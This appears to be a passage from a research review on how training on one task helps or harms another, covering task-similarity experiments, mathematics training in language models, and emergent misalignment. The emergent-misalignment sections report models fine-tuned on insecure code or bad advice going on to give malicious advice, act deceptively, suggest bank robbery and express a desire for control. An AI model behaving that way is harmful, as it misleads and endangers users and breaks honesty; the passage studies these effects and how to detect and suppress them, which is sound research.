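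People showed a similar but weaker pattern. In the 30-degree group, 38 of the 80 people who learned task B applied its rule when they returned to task A, and the other 42 kept to task A's rule. Those who switched rules had adapted to task B more easily. Their accuracy dropped by 0.06, compared with 0.21 for the others. They were also better at predicting winter plant locations they had not been told, but worse at remembering the summer locations, which followed no rule.

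Holton and colleagues reproduced both kinds of learner by changing the size of the networks' initial weights:

| Networks in the 30-degree group | Small initial weights | Large initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between the planes for the two tasks | 0.5° | 75° |
| Drop in accuracy on starting task B | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy on the plant with no winter feedback | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Probability of using the new rule on returning to task A | 1.00 | 0.20 |

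Small initial weights also favoured sharing in the neural race, but there every route had the same correct answers, so sharing did no harm. Here, the same tendency to share made the networks learn task B faster and forget task A. The evidence is causal in that changing one setting produced both effects, but that setting affects more than sharing.

*The effects of task similarity during representation learning* reports a similar result from another network, which learned faster when two tasks used identical dimensions and had similar structures. Tasks with similar but non-identical dimensions interfered.

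In both studies, harm occurred when two tasks used the same parts of the network but required those parts to do different things. This would explain why the results seem to conflict, with similar tasks helping each other and dissimilar ones doing harm in language models. Yelp and SST-2 both require a judgement of whether a review is positive, so they resemble the condition in which the rule stayed the same. The dissimilar language tasks already relied on some of the same connections and did not get separate ones, unlike the tasks in the 180-degree condition.

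### Does training on mathematics help elsewhere?

Developers often train language models heavily on mathematics because a program can check the answers, and many hope that the models will reason better in general. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models and found that many had improved at mathematics without improving at other tasks. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better on other tasks than models trained by supervised fine-tuning.

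In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, and training rewards the ones with correct answers. To compare the two methods, the researchers used both to train Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. A larger Qwen model supplied the solutions to imitate. The table shows average scores on three groups of four tests.

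| Tests | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four individual scores average 51.0.)

The model learned a lot of mathematics with both methods, but supervised fine-tuning more than halved its score on the simpler tasks. Since the problems and the starting model were the same, the training method must have caused the difference.

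Other reasoning improved less broadly than the averages suggest. Scores on ACPBench, a planning test, rose from 10.7 to 68.6 with supervised fine-tuning and to 65.4 with reinforcement learning. Without that test, the average was 36.6 before training, 37.5 after supervised fine-tuning and 46.2 after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-14B-Base had not had the usual chat-assistant training, so some of the jump on ACPBench may come from learning to give answers in the expected form.

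Huan and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning does more harm than reinforcement learning because it changes the model's internal representations more, but their measurements only partly support this. On the simpler tasks, activations shifted by an average of 38.2 with supervised fine-tuning and 36.9 with reinforcement learning, a small difference that hardly explains the gap between their scores of 21.1 and 53.2.

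After supervised fine-tuning, the model carried a habit of deliberating over to a task where it wasn't useful. When the researchers asked for an email to a boss about resigning, supervised fine-tuning had changed the model's preferences for 158 tokens in its reply, compared with 14 for reinforcement learning. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a long mathematical solution.

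### The same mathematics, opposite effects

Later work found that reinforcement learning doesn't reliably transfer either. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming, but did not improve its performance on all tasks.

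They explain this with a simplified model of reasoning. A language model first chooses a strategy z, such as searching through all the cases or applying a formula, and then carries it out. Let π₀ be the probability of choosing a strategy before training and π the probability afterwards. After training on a single problem x, the probabilities for a new problem x′ are

π(z|x′) ∝ π₀(z|x′) · [π(z|x) / π₀(z|x)]^c,

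where c measures the overlap between the features of the two problems. If c is 0, training on x has no effect on x′.

For example, suppose a model can solve x by using a formula or by searching, and training raises the probability that it uses the formula from 30% to 90%. On x′, the model originally chose each strategy half the time. If c is 1, it will now choose the formula about 95% of the time. That helps if x′ needs a formula. If x′ needs a search, the chance of choosing the right strategy falls from 50% to about 5%. The overlap, which is the same in both cases, determines how strongly the preference carries over, but whether this helps depends on which strategy x′ needs.

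This is the clearest theoretical reason why transfer does not automatically follow from sharing features, but it depends on strong assumptions. One is that the features stay fixed during training, whereas fine-tuning a real model can change them.

Qwen's answers changed in a way that fits the theory. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the answers after training used a strategy absent from the 16 earlier answers to the same question. The original model may have used these strategies too rarely for them to appear in 16 answers, or training may have taught it new ones.

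A narrower range of strategies can hurt performance even in mathematics. After training, the models often solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. One exception was a task called BoxNet, which Qwen had rarely solved before training. Its success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) directly measured whether training on different subjects changes a model's weights in similar directions. If g_A and g_B are the gradients of the loss on two subjects, a small training step of size η on subject A lowers the loss on B by about η g_A·g_B, or raises it if the gradients point in opposing directions. Most cosines between gradients lay between −0.15 and 0.15, so most pairs of subjects were close to independent. Questions about tables had positive cosines with science,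 logic and simulation. Mathematics and programming had negative cosines with almost every other subject, and the most negative with each other. The paper suggests that Qwen3 was already so good at both that further training only sharpened specialised skills. If so, mathematics could have helped more at an earlier stage of training.

Another result suggests that transfer depends on the training method. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. The model also improved on four other mathematics tests, and that improvement came from the reinforcement learning stage, not the earlier imitation stage.

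In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a student model wrote its own answers and a teacher model guided it. Training on programming or science questions generally improved the student's mathematics, even without any mathematics questions. The relationship between teacher and student could matter more than the subject. The improvement doesn't necessarily come from programming or science, because a teacher that is good at mathematics may pass on some of that ability while guiding the student on other subjects.

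### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far more broadly than intended. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the model then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers in the original study was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a fixed set of 48.

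Training on secure code did not produce the effect. The effect also largely disappeared when the requests asked for the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the code alone was not enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that gives users insecure code without telling them it is insecure.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect from training on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. A GPT-4o model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on good advice about the same subjects had no such effect.

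To find out what had changed, the OpenAI researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
2. They added each of these features to the activations of the original model to see which ones caused misaligned answers.
3. They subtracted the most effective features from the activations of the misaligned models to see whether the bad behaviour decreased.

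Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. Several of the other nine represented sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

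Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned to represent many kinds of character from its original training text. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice about cars activates the feature for a malicious character, because this makes the advice more likely and so reduces the loss. The same feature affects answers on many other subjects, such as money and politics, so the model's behaviour changes on those too.

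When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, it also became broadly misaligned. A reward contains far less information than a set of written answers, so this result provides some support for the idea that the model already represented such behaviour and training only needed to activate that representation.

The effect was easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training on a similar amount of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, as one would expect if misaligned answers and insecure code depend partly on different features.

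### Is it one shared feature?

Adding and subtracting a feature in a finished model shows that the feature can control the behaviour. Testing whether fine-tuning needs that feature to cause the behaviour requires intervening during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports such a test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7% of answers were misaligned. When the researchers removed a small set of persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate was zero. Adding those directions to the original model without fine-tuning produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%.

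Removing the same directions from the weight updates instead left the rate almost unchanged, at 26.6%. The model could evidently still learn to use the persona directions through other changes to its weights. Removing them from the activations blocked that use no matter how the weights changed. These results are strong evidence that broad misalignment in this model depended on a representation it already had, but they come from a single model.

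Different harmful datasets also seem to change the weights in similar ways. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* found that the weight updates from several datasets pointed in fairly similar directions. Models with weights partway between those of two misaligned models remained coherent and broadly misaligned.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* explains why training might favour the broad change. Models could learn to behave badly only on the narrow task, but the general solution was more stable and more efficient. This fits the common claim that reusing something general is efficient, although here the result was undesirable. A group of experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict the broad change.

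Superposition offers a competing explanation. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes a proposal by Minegishi and colleagues that strengthening one feature also strengthens others whose directions overlap with it. In that case, insecure code and malicious advice could have separate features, as long as the directions of those features overlap. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because features that occur together in text often have overlapping directions, as they did in the autoencoder trained on Wikipedia. Removing a set of directions wouldn't distinguish the explanations either, since it would suppress misalignment under both.

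Some results count against the idea that a single persona explains everything. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that misalignment decreased as the test prompts became less similar to the training data. In extreme cases, removing the direction associated with misalignment in one model increased misalignment in a model trained on different data. Wang and colleagues found that the kind of misbehaviour depended on the dataset. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful recommendations.

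Data that isn't malicious can also have broad effects. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, training a model to take a particular stance on a narrow issue led it to adopt a wider ideology. As of November 2026, researchers still disagreed about the cause of such effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the main explanations make competing predictions, but researchers have tested them on different models and datasets, so the results can't show which is right.

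### When sharing helped and when it harmed

In these experiments, whether training on one task helped or harmed another depended less on how much the two tasks shared than on whether they needed the shared part to change in the same way. The last column of the table reports the most direct intervention on sharing.

| Training and test | Effect | Intervention on sharing |
|---|---|---|
| New plants, same rule | Gain | None |
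| New plants, rule changed by 30° | Faster learning, then forgetting | Indirect, through the initial weights |
| New plants, rule changed by 180° | Neither gain nor forgetting | None |
| One set of reviews, then another | Gain | None |
| Reviews, then translation | Loss | Freezing shared parts, with no random comparison |
| Mathematics, then other subjects | Gain or loss, depending on the model and method | None |
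| Bad code or advice, then general questions | Broad misalignment | Removing persona directions during training |

Sharing features helped the new task without harming the old one when the old answer was still right for the new task. It helped the new task but harmed the old one when the old answer was close enough to speed up learning but had to change. When the tasks used separate directions, training on one neither helped nor harmed the other. Freezing the old network can prevent the harm to the old task, as it did when recurrent networks reused their mechanisms for a new memory task, but the network can then learn only what its existing mechanisms allow.

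The mathematics studies are good tests of training methods because the researchers varied the method and kept the problems the same. They are weaker evidence about feature sharing, which the researchers did not manipulate. The persona-direction experiment is much stronger evidence about sharing, but it concerns a general disposition rather than a skill.

A comparable test of a skill would fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on plain sums, with and without its 28 shared addition neurons frozen, and then test it on questions about months. If fine-tuning improved its answers, and freezing those neurons removed the improvement but freezing 28 others did not, the shared mechanism would be the likely cause of the transfer.
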